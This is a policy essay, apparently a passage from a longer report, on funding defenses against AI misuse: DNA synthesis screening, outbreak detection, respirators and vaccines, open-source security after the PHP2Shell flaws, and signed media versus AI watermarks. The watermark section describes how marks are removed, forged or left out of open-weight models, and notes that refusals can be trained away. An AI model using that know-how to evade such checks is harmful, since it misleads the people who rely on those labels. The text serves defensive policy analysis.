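American guidance on nucleic acid screening began in 2010 as a voluntary "best practice," according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). An executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace those rules, and the replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late.

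NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a new policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

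The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorized. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many machines already in use, which manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back but don't have to (Wang, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*).

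The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, into one law that covers every supplier. The House bill has been in committee since August 31, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). A law would also be harder for the next president to undo. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned that suppliers might not invest in screening if the rules changed with each administration.

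Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 would impose screening duties on suppliers. EU ministers agreed on a Biotech Act directive in June 2026 (Euronews, *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive*, 2026), but the wider reform was still under debate in July (The Munich Eye, *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures*). American law could affect suppliers abroad before European law does, since Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers.

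The American policy takes full effect in October 2027, about 29 months after the executive order that called for it. Many large suppliers already screened voluntarily, and the software existed. If governments need more than two years to put a rule this modest into effect, they can't expect to prepare biological defenses in the few months it takes an open-weight model to match a leading closed one.

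### Noticing an outbreak early

The first step in responding to an outbreak is detecting it. Hospitals usually detect one when enough patients arrive with the same unexplained illness, but by then many more people are infected. Sewage testing gives an earlier warning because infected people often shed a virus before they see a doctor, and some never see one. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered booster vaccines to children aged one to nine before the city had any cases of paralysis.

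Testing travelers can also provide early warning. In 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began collecting voluntary nose swabs from passengers at major airports. Within months the program reported one coronavirus variant about six weeks before any other American laboratory did. It later added testing of wastewater from aircraft.

Both examples involved viruses that scientists were already looking for. To find an unfamiliar pathogen, a laboratory can use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, including harmless bacteria and traces of food. Software then flags any sequences that seem engineered or are quickly becoming more common from week to week. Anthropic has asked for monitoring that can detect unfamiliar pathogens, which would require something like this.

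Detecting a new virus in sewage by metagenomic sequencing is expensive because the virus makes up a tiny share of the genetic material. If one in ten million genetic fragments came from the virus, and the software needed 100 viral fragments to raise an alarm, the laboratory would have to read a billion fragments. To detect the outbreak when it was half the size, it would have to read two billion. If cases double every five days, each doubling of the sequencing bill gives five more days of warning. The extra days help a great deal if officials have respirators or drugs to distribute, but not if they have nothing to offer and would wait for hospital cases anyway.

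### Respirators and clean air

A respirator seals against the face and filters particles out of the air, whether they carry influenza, a coronavirus or an engineered pathogen. Under American workplace rules, employers can assume that a properly fitted half-face respirator reduces the particles its wearer inhales by 90%, though a loose one protects much less.

By 2020, the US stockpile had run down to about 12 million N95 respirators, the common disposable kind, while health officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion masks. Hospitals had to reuse disposable respirators for days. Factories take months to expand production, and in a pandemic every country orders at the same time.

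Reusable respirators would make a stockpile cheaper to maintain. One costs roughly $30 and lasts for years if the user cleans it and changes the filters. Buying one for each of 50 million essential workers would cost a government about $1.5 billion, or $150 million a year if it replaced them every ten years, not counting filters, storage and delivery. It could buy them within a year or two. The main uncertainty is whether people would know how to wear them, so part of the money should go to fitting and training.

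Cleaner indoor air protects people without requiring them to do anything. Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, filters remove particles, and both reduce the amount of virus that builds up in a room. The CDC recommends at least five air changes an hour, meaning that each hour the room receives five times its volume in clean air. If a classroom gets two air changes an hour and the school adds filters that provide the equivalent of four more, the virus in the air would settle at about a third of its former level. Someone sitting beside an infected child would benefit less, because the child's breath would reach them before it reached the filter.

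A portable filter costs a few hundred dollars and works as soon as someone plugs it in, while rebuilding a school's ventilation can take years. Health officials compared elementary schools in the state of Georgia in late 2020 and found 39% fewer COVID-19 cases in those that had improved ventilation. The schools may have differed in other ways, so ventilation might not explain the whole difference.

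Far-ultraviolet light could clean the air faster than either. It can kill microbes while people are in the room because it barely gets through the outer layer of dead skin, whereas conventional germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes. In 2022, British and American researchers used it to reduce airborne bacteria by 98% in a room-sized chamber. There is less evidence from ordinary buildings, where the light can also react with oxygen to form ozone, an irritant. Public money could pay for trials that measure infections and not just bacteria in a chamber. Few companies would fund those trials, since their competitors would benefit equally.

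All these measures would also reduce colds and influenza, so they would be useful even if no attack came. This makes them easier to justify to taxpayers than a vaccine for a disease that may never appear.

### Drugs and vaccines

A broad-spectrum drug works against many pathogens, so doctors might already have one when a new disease appears. Antibiotics work this way against bacteria. Viruses are harder to treat this way because they multiply using the machinery of human cells, and a drug that blocks that machinery can harm the patient. Developers therefore look for features that related viruses share.

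Antiviral drugs had mixed results during COVID-19. Remdesivir, which its maker had already tested against Ebola, received emergency authorization in the United States less than four months after scientists published the coronavirus's genetic sequence. It shortened hospital stays in one large trial but barely changed the death rate in another. Paxlovid, designed for this coronavirus, reduced hospitalizations and deaths by 89% in its main trial but arrived almost two years after the sequence. Governments can also stockpile the wrong drug. Britain spent £424 million on the influenza drug Tamiflu, which reviewers later found shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day.

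Vaccines offer longer protection, and vaccine platforms make them faster to design. With an mRNA vaccine, the developer changes the genetic instructions but keeps the rest of the product and uses the same factory. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the release of the virus's genetic sequence and gave it to the first volunteer about nine weeks after the release. Testing and manufacturing took most of the remaining time.

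Operation Warp Speed, the American program that began in May 2020, spent money to shorten that part. Normally a company builds a factory after its vaccine has passed its trials. The government committed about $18 billion, much of it to pay companies to manufacture doses during the trials, and accepted that it would throw away the doses of any vaccine that failed. Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days after the sequence was published, and the United States followed nine days later. Pfizer had not taken the program's research money but had a contract for nearly $2 billion of doses. American officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020 but reached about three million.

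The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, wants to cut the 326 days to 100. The G7 countries endorsed this goal in 2021, and CEPI sought $3.5 billion for a five-year plan. Its main method is to develop prototype vaccines in advance for each family of viruses that might cause a pandemic. COVID-19 vaccines came quickly partly because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years, whereas HIV still has no vaccine after four decades. A vaccine for an engineered pathogen unlike any of the prototypes could take far longer than 100 days. The American government has also made the goal harder to reach by cancelling contracts for mRNA vaccines.

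A hundred days is a long time in an outbreak. If scientists recognized a new disease when only 10 people had it, and cases doubled every five days, about 10 million people would have caught it by day 100. If respirators and clean air lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, 320 people would have caught it. Real outbreaks slow down as people change their behavior, but fast vaccines still depend heavily on protection that works from the first day, which a budget for vaccines alone would not cover.

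### Which defenses both camps name

In June 2026, two Washington think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organized an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. The signers of FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) include Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block AI releases, and Kapoor, who rejects nonproliferation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who promotes open models, also signed. So did Aviya Skowron, policy head of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that releases such models. The signers wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI" and called the evidence on current AI danger "genuinely mixed."

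GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) calls mandatory screening a rare point of consensus, and the list of signers supports that description. Unlike the joint essay by Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters, the signers ask for one specific law. They also want suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace an order that looked harmless when it shipped.

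There is less agreement on the other defenses. Anthropic's list and Buterin's both include outbreak monitoring and cleaner air. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, lists much the same measures in *Resilience in the age of AI*, where he argues for defenses that work against any pathogen. He was describing grants by the OpenAI Foundation, which was finalizing a total of more than $130 million for biological defense, cyber defense, AI safety and young people. Those grants are private money, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI wants taxpayers to fund. Among open-source advocates, Narayanan and Kapoor mention screening and the tracking of dangerous materials, while the companies that defended open weights in July mentioned no biological defenses.

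### Is mandatory screening spending or a restriction?

Mandatory screening is a defensive technology, but most of it is not publicly funded. Suppliers pay for the software and staff, and pass some of the cost on to laboratories. Congress would be limiting what suppliers may sell, and to whom, partly because another industry's products had made misuse easier. The letter therefore shows that people in both camps will accept a mandatory defense, but not that they would vote for a larger biodefense budget.

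Open-source advocates object to limits on AI models because they burden companies that have done no harm. DNA screening does too, but there are good reasons to treat it differently. A supplier can check the sequence it is about to ship, while the purpose of a request to an AI model is often unclear. Customers can copy a model's weights around the world in seconds, which they can't do with a vial of DNA. Screening also leaves nearly all research unaffected, whereas a ban on releasing a model would take it away from everyone.

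Many DNA suppliers also want the rule. The heads of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed the June letter. Suppliers that screen have to compete with others that save money by not screening, and a law would remove that disadvantage. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argues that a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would protect American companies rather than handicap them, because it would cover every supplier that sells to American customers. Congress would still have to check whether small suppliers could afford to comply.

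DNA synthesis becomes more comparable to AI as benchtop synthesizers spread. Once a laboratory owns a machine that makes DNA, no supplier sees what it makes, just as no AI company sees what people ask a downloaded model. The American policy is to build the check into new machines, which is possible because manufacturers can design hardware that won't run without authorization, but developers of open-weight models have not found a way to build in refusals that users can't remove.

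Screening does need some public money. NIST has to write the standards, keep the list of dangerous sequences current and test whether suppliers catch them, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding." Wang reports that Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who signed the letter, told *Science* the agency has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Gronvall also wants more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness, since screening is only one tool. If Congress made screening mandatory for everyone without funding NIST, the agency might not have the staff to test whether suppliers meet its standards.

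## What can cyber defense money buy?

AI has made software flaws easy to find, so money for cyber defense now does the most good after they are found. Governments can pay people to write and release fixes, help small organizations install them, and replace the kind of code that keeps producing flaws. Supporters of AI restrictions and supporters of open models agree more clearly on spending here than in biodefense, because Anthropic and several open-source groups have all asked for public money to maintain free software.

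### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

An attacker can use a software flaw until the people who run the software install a fix. Before they can install it, someone has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, write the fix and release it.

| Step | What AI speeds up | What still waits for people |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Searching millions of lines of code | Deciding which software to search |
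| Confirm | Reproducing the problem and spotting duplicate reports | Judging how serious it is |
| Fix | Drafting and testing repairs | Choosing a repair that won't break other software |
| Ship | Very little | Packaging the fix for each system and releasing it everywhere at once |
| Install | Very little | Testing, scheduling a shutdown, replacing unsupported versions |

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the whole process takes defenders 120 days, including 30 to find the flaw. An AI model that finds it in one day cuts the total to 91 days. An attacker with the same model also saves 29 days, but has far less left to do after finding the flaw.

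Making it easier to search for flaws also creates work for the people who check the results. A small group of volunteers and contractors handles security reports for PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Between July 1 and mid-October 2026, they published 15 flaws and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, harmless or impossible to reproduce, according to Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*. AI tools have made such reports much easier to write, and ruling out a false report can take as long as confirming a real one. The team uses AI to test reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch. The team still has a backlog, which would grow if a government paid only for more searching.

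### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the U.S. Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test how much of this work software could do without people. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, describes how teams built programs that used language models to find and patch flaws in real open-source projects written in the programming languages C and Java. DARPA planted flaws in the code so that it could score the results.

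DARPA (2024) announced that seven teams had each won $2 million and a place in the final at the August 2024 semifinal. A year later, Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million and the security company Trail of Bits won the second prize of $3 million. The third prize was $1.5 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for using their models, according to *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* by ARPA-H, the federal agency for health research. ARPA-H helped run the contest because hospitals depend on the same open-source code as everyone else.

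The AIxCC final covered 54 million lines of code with 70 planted flaws. The teams found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. In the semifinal, they had found 37% and patched 25%. Elsewhere, DARPA reports 86% and 68% for the final. Those percentages match the same counts if DARPA left out seven of the planted flaws.

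The programs also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C, CyberScoop reported. The sample is small, but the failure in C matters because much of the world's basic software is written in that language.

DARPA's best-known figure is a cost of about $152 per successful task. A task could also mean demonstrating a flaw or assessing someone else's report, and several teams could succeed at the same one, so this isn't the cost of repairing a flaw. In the final, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 different flaws they patched, 43 planted and 11 real. That is still cheap compared with the rewards for reporting a single serious flaw, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But it leaves out the prizes and the two years of engineering, and a contest patch doesn't have to satisfy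 the thousands of people whose own programs depend on the old behavior.

The finalists had to release their systems as open source. DARPA and other agencies then offered another $1.4 million to teams that applied the systems to software that critical infrastructure relies on, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000. That is $10,000 per flaw. The program manager said that teams had continued to find and patch flaws after the money stopped. Attackers can download the systems too, a risk DARPA accepted, as open-source advocates do with bug-finding tools in general.

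### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP showed how slow the later steps can be. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. They affected every version of PHP back to one from 2012.

Two years earlier, in 2024, the security firm Quarkslab had audited PHP with money from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. While fixing one of the problems Quarkslab reported, a developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory when it ran out of space. Nobody could show how to turn this into an attack, and the proposed fixes would have broken older programs, made it easier to knock sites offline, or required changes to a huge number of add-ons. The security team made decisions by consensus, and work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the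 delay "a structural failure" and blames both how the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

AI then made the old problem urgent. The security company Calif began an AI-assisted audit on July 30, 2026, and reported a working attack 12 days later. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz found it later in August. Fixing it became the top priority for the Foundation's security staff. They eventually worked through weekends, but still took about ten weeks to prepare a release.

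They planned to publish the fix on October 22, once the organizations that distribute PHP had packaged it. On the afternoon of October 20, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online. About five hours later, Calif accidentally posted a video of its attack (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). Then Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, released it early, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks had justified this, but Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't withstand scrutiny. PHP's developers moved the official release up to October 21. The first suspicious request reached one security firm's decoy servers about 16 hours before the official release, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

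Many organizations restricted or shut down their online services without waiting to see whether they could patch in time. Irei (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation limited access to their sites. The Dutch government took down DigiD, the system its citizens use to log in to public services. Knebel (2026) reported in *Der Staat fährt schwarz. Oktober 2026 im E-Government-Rückblick* that France disconnected its prefectures' websites, and that 32 British government services and the sites of two German university hospitals went offline.

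By October 26 the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, had listed both flaws as under attack, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Sanabria, a security analyst, knew of no breaches in late October and found that none of the publicly available attack code worked. He credited luck, because the flaws were unusually hard to exploit. On October 30 Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the world had largely averted a wave of hacked websites. Attacks may have spread after that, since Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) described the flaws as widely exploited by mid-November. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers released more fixes that month, for seven critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell.

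In December Irei asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The outcome doesn't settle this, because the shutdowns and the difficulty of the attack could each explain why so little happened in the first days. The episode supports giving defenders early access to strong AI tools, since they had ten weeks to work on a repair before the leak, and the attempts on OffSeq's decoys came only after it. But PHP's code is public, so an attacker with a comparable model could have found the same flaws in August.

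### What public money would have changed

The Sovereign Tech Agency is the clearest example of a government paying to maintain open-source software. Germany set it up in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, and in its early years it had between €10 million and €25 million a year. It has given more than €24.6 million to over 60 projects, including the Python programming language and the FreeBSD operating system, according to *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development* (Nestor, 2026). That averages about €400,000 per project. The agency also runs a fellowship for maintainers, the people who keep open-source software working (Groh and Krakenbürger, *The Sovereign Tech Fund*).

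It is hard to say how much security this money has bought, since success means attacks that never happen. PHP is a useful test because the agency's audit led developers to the problem two years before anyone could exploit it. A prompt repair might have prevented the emergency in October. The audit money covered the search but not the engineers needed to choose between several bad repairs. With a grant for one or two more people who understood PHP's core, developers might have released a fix in 2025.

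More money might not have been enough, because the team also needed a way to settle disagreements among its members. A funder could have required one, for example by making payment depend on a deadline for resolving serious problems. The team has since begun changing its process so that a majority can decide. No grant to PHP's developers would have prevented the leak, because it started after the fix was nearly ready and involved companies that already had the information.

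Funding for PHP's upkeep is small compared with what governments spend on products built with it. Bergmann (2026) points out in *Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP* that Germany has budgeted €108 million over four years for a new version of the PHP-based system that runs its federal websites, while the PHP Foundation received $730,534 from all its supporters in 2025. If Germany added 1% to that project's budget for PHP's upkeep, the Foundation would get about €270,000 a year, more than a third of its 2025 income. Knebel makes a similar proposal, that public agencies buy maintenance for the free software they use through their ordinary contracts. He compares agencies that use it without paying for maintenance to passengers who ride without a ticket.

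Open-source advocates have asked for much larger sums. A study for the think tank OpenForum Europe proposed a European version of the German fund, with at least €350 million from the next EU budget, according to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025). That would be €50 million a year over the usual seven-year budget. Open-source leaders, companies and researchers repeated the request to the European Commission in OpenForum Europe's *Public Letter* (2026). The Open Source Initiative, which opposes the model restrictions under discussion in Washington, has also called for this kind of fund, according to its *OSI welcomes the European Union's "Tech Sovereignty" package*. Anthropic also wants governments to pay for open-source upkeep, so people who disagree about limits on AI models want taxpayers to fund the same thing.

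They have different reasons, though. The European campaign is mostly about depending less on foreign technology, and its supporters would want the money even without AI-discovered flaws. Some open-source advocates want companies to pay rather than governments. The EFF responded to the surge in AI-discovered flaws, about 13,000 in one month, by calling on technology companies to fund open-source security, according to Goodtech's *Failles générées par l'IA*. Companies profit from this software, but each has a reason to let the others pay for its security.

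### Private programs

Some companies already contribute. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with up to $100 million in usage credits for its Mythos Preview model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Calif audited PHP through OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, and the Linux Foundation has a program called Akrites. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance shares security tools.

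Such programs can move faster than a government. PHP's maintainers had access to Mythos earlier in the year, and OpenAI gave them Daybreak Red, a restricted service for checking whether a reported attack works. Few public agencies could have offered comparable access, because they don't own the models. The Sovereign Tech Agency's total funding since 2022 is about a quarter of the value of the credits Anthropic promised.

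Credits for an AI model pay for the steps that AI has already made cheap. They don't pay a maintainer's salary, and the additional reports they fund can add to that person's work. Access can also depend on connections. Daubois writes that PHP's access to Mythos came "mostly through connections" made at Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that supports open-source security, and that having a foundation behind PHP helped. A component that one volunteer maintains at night may be just as important to the internet, but that volunteer is much less likely to know anyone at an AI company. Public funders could concentrate on such projects and leave the famous ones to companies.

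### Removing whole classes of flaws

Finding flaws one at a time never ends if programmers keep making the same mistakes. Many of the worst flaws come from code written in C and C++, older languages that leave the programmer to manage the computer's memory. A program might write past the end of the space set aside for a password, or keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. An attacker who controls what ends up there can sometimes take over the machine. Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70% of the serious flaws in major products to memory mistakes. PHP2Shell also came from memory mistakes, which were possible because PHP's core is written in C.

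Memory-safe languages such as Rust check for these mistakes before a program can run, or stop the program when one occurs. DARPA's TRACTOR program aims to translate C into Rust automatically. A simple translator can already convert the code line by line, but the result is still structured like C and has to switch off many of Rust's checks. A good translator has to work out what the original programmer intended, such as which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory, and language models may be able to help. Engineers then run the old and new versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference.

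Governments could get much of the protection of a full rewrite at a fraction of the cost by paying for memory-safe code only in new components and the most exposed old ones, such as those that read files from strangers. Google began writing much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. The share of Android's flaws that came from memory mistakes fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, partly because old code gets safer as people find and fix its remaining flaws.

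PHP would be difficult to rewrite because many add-ons connect directly to its C code, creating the same compatibility problem that stalled the repair in 2024. A safer language also can't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. Log4Shell, a flaw that exposed a large part of the internet in 2021, was in software written in Java, which is memory-safe. Formal verification, one of the defenses Buterin favors, can rule out some of those mistakes as well. In a DARPA project in the 2010s, engineers used it on key parts of an unmanned helicopter's software. Hackers hired to test it started with access to one of the helicopter's computers but couldn't reach the flight controls. Formal verification has required scarce specialists, so engineers have mostly used it for small pieces of critical software.

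### Schools, hospitals, utilities and small agencies

A fix protects only the organizations that install it. PHP's developers patched version 8.2 and later, and stopped supporting older versions. Of 5.1 million internet addresses that appeared to run PHP, at least 758,000 reported an unsupported version, and the security firm Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Owners of unsupported versions have to move to a newer one, which can break their websites, and a small town may have lost touch with the contractor who built its site.

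Some towns and agencies don't know what software they run. Knebel argues that public bodies had little choice but to take their websites offline in October because they lacked an inventory of their software. An agency with an up-to-date list could have checked within minutes which of its sites used PHP and left the others online. Governments can require suppliers to provide such lists and can pay for a tool that keeps them current, which is much cheaper than replacing the software.

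With shared systems, small agencies would not have to do their own patching. Australia runs more than 370 websites for 115 government bodies on one platform, so one team can update all of them. Bergmann writes that the European Commission began moving its sites to a shared platform in 2019 because separate customized versions had become harder to patch. A flaw in a shared platform exposes every site on it, but the agencies Bergmann describes were mostly using the same open-source software already. A central team will also usually fix a flaw sooner than a hundred part-time administrators would.

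Hospitals have a harder problem, because a bad update to an infusion pump can injure a patient. Staff have to test each fix on equipment that is often in use, and may need the manufacturer's approval. ARPA-H has committed more than $50 million to UPGRADE, a program meant to build digital copies of a hospital's devices so that software can test fixes on them first. If the program works, it would speed up testing, a step that AI has barely affected. Until then, a hospital can put a filter in front of a vulnerable device to block known attacks, or keep it on a separate network.

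When the Federal Communications Commission offered $200 million for cybersecurity in American schools and libraries, applicants requested $3.7 billion. Many of them need people more than products, because someone has to install whatever a grant buys.

That is also true of water utilities. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many of which serve small towns and have no security staff. If one engineer could visit 50 systems a year, spending a few days at each to install updates and disconnect equipment that doesn't need to be online, the country would need 1,000 engineers. At $150,000 each, they would cost $150 million a year. Hiring them would probably take longer than finding the money, because private companies compete for the same people.

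## Should governments fund proof of authentic content or require watermarks on AI output?

Public money does more good when it pays for proof that real photos and recordings are genuine, because that proof works whichever AI model made the fakes. Governments have mostly ordered AI companies to mark their output instead, which costs taxpayers very little. These rules reach people who make fakes with ordinary apps, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch the mark off. Supporters of AI restrictions and supporters of open models can both back digitally signing real media. Open-source advocates object to marking rules mainly where the rules bind people who release or host open models.

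A company with perfectly secure software can still lose money if its staff believe a fake. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) describes a Hong Kong case in which a multinational lost $25.6 million after a video call. Everyone on the call except the victim, including the chief financial officer, was an AI-made imitation.

### How a camera signs a photo

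The main standard for signing real media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Its records are called Content Credentials. When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It puts the hash in a record with the time and the camera model, then signs the record with a secret key stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the secret key can create it. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a real camera.

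A newspaper editor then crops and brightens the picture. The editing program computes a new hash, lists the changes and signs the new entry with its own key, while the camera's original record stays attached. When a reader opens the picture, software checks both signatures and compares the hash with the image. If someone has since painted a shark into the floodwater, the hash no longer matches and the software reports a problem.

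The signatures show who signed the file and what changes the signers declared, but they can't show whether the caption is true or what the photographer left out of the frame.

### Where signing fails

Usually the record simply gets lost, because a screenshot copies the picture without its attached data and many apps delete that data when they shrink a photo. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes a partial remedy, in which the publisher also hides a watermark in the picture or stores a fingerprint of it, so that software can find a copy of the record kept elsewhere. Watermarks are better suited for this than for marking fakes, because whoever publishes a real photo wants the mark to survive.

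An attacker can also steal a key or trick a camera into signing something false. In 2025 a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode on a Nikon camera to get the camera to sign an AI-made image of a dog flying a plane. Nikon cancelled all the certificates it had issued for signing pictures, including those of honest users. This is how the system should respond to a breach, but a newspaper that had relied on those signatures would have had to verify its pictures some other way.

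Staged scenes are harder to deal with. A camera pointed at a sharp print of an AI image will correctly sign a photo of the print. Depth sensors can catch some of these tricks, but they can't tell a real riot from one staged with actors.

The biggest weakness of signing real photos is low adoption. If only 2% of them are signed, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a photo is fake, because most real photos lack one too. If 90% were signed and fakers could not get signatures, a missing signature would make the odds that a photo is fake ten times higher. Each newsroom that starts signing therefore makes everyone else's signatures slightly more useful, but gets little of that benefit itself. Markets underpay for disease monitoring for the same reason, and this is the best argument for a subsidy.

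### How a generator hides a watermark

A language model usually has several suitable candidates for the next word. In 2023, University of Maryland researchers published a watermarking method that uses a secret key and the previous word to select half of the vocabulary, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from that half. After "the water was," the favored words might include "cold" and "deep" but not "chilly" or "murky," and the sentence reads naturally either way. A detector with the same key works out which words were favored at each step and counts how many of them appear in the text.

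In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would happen to be words the watermark favors. A count of 140 is strong evidence of a watermark, since ordinary writing would reach it less than once in 100 million tries. A short message gives much weaker evidence. In 20 words, a count of 14 is the same proportion, but ordinary writing would reach it about once in 17 tries.

Rewriting also weakens the signal. If someone has another model rephrase half of the 200 words, the expected count falls to 120, which about one in 350 unmarked texts would also reach. A university that used 120 as its threshold would wrongly flag about 28 of 10,000 honest essays. A higher threshold would miss the rewritten text. It is also hard to watermark text where only one word fits, as in a list of capital cities or in much computer code.

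SynthID, Google's watermarking system, covers text, images, audio and video. For images, one neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels and another learns to recognize the pattern. During training, Google crops, shrinks and compresses the marked images so that the second network learns to recognize the pattern after ordinary edits. By mid-2025 Google had marked more than 10 billion items with SynthID. When it tested the text version on nearly 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot, users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally.

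### Removing and forging the mark

A watermark that survives cropping may not survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. Most attacks use another AI model to redraw the image slightly, which preserves what people see but disturbs the hidden pattern. In a 2024 research contest, the winning team removed about 96% of the watermarks with little visible damage. Researchers at the University of Waterloo reported in 2025 that their tool defeated Google's SynthID watermark on 79% of images, a figure Google disputed. Newer watermarks may be harder to remove, but no developer has shown one that withstands every attack.

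Forged watermarks may be just as harmful. The California committee says that someone can feed a real photo into an AI generator and get it back almost unchanged, but with a watermark added. A politician caught on video taking a bribe could do this to the video and then cite the watermark as proof that it was fake. A signature from the camera that recorded the bribe would be good evidence against that claim, so each method can compensate for a weakness in the other.

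According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), the drafters of the EU's voluntary code concluded that no single marking technique is good enough, and they ask companies to use at least two layers where necessary. For example, a company might attach a signed record that identifies an image as AI-generated and also hide a watermark in the pixels. A screenshot of the image would lose the record but probably keep the watermark.

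### Why a watermark rule reaches some fakes and misses others

For most models, the watermark is a separate step in the software that runs the model, so anyone with the weights can leave it out, as they can a filter. Users of the original Stable Diffusion image model removed it by deleting one line of code. Some researchers have trained the watermark into the weights, but further training can weaken or remove it, as it can a model's refusals.

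Supporters of a mandate can reply that most people who make fakes use whatever app is on their phone. If, hypothetically, 800 of every 1,000 fakes came from services that obey the rule, and the watermark survived on 70% of those, social networks that checked for it could label 560 fakes. That would be a useful result for a cheap rule, even if it stopped no experts.

The other 440 fakes would have no label, and some people might trust them more as a result. Psychologists have found that when a website puts warnings on some false headlines, readers become more likely to believe the false ones without warnings. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote California's marking law, cites a similar danger in the committee's analysis. The unlabeled fakes would also tend to come from the most determined actors, such as foreign intelligence agencies, and may do more harm than the average fake.

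Labels don't help against some abuses. The committee's analysis describes apps, many built on open models, that turn ordinary photos of girls into nude images. Sites offering this had over 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. A girl whose classmates share such a picture suffers even if everyone knows it is fake. The EU responded by banning AI systems designed to make such images, with a grace period that ended on December 2, 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

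### The law in December 2026

The EU, California and China all require AI companies to mark what their systems produce, but they place different duties on everyone else.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media covered | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required where technically feasible | Required in the file's data |
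| Visible label | Deepfakes and some text on public matters | No longer required | Required where the content could mislead people |
| Sites that host models | No separate marking duty | Duty from January 2027 | No separate duty for model weights |
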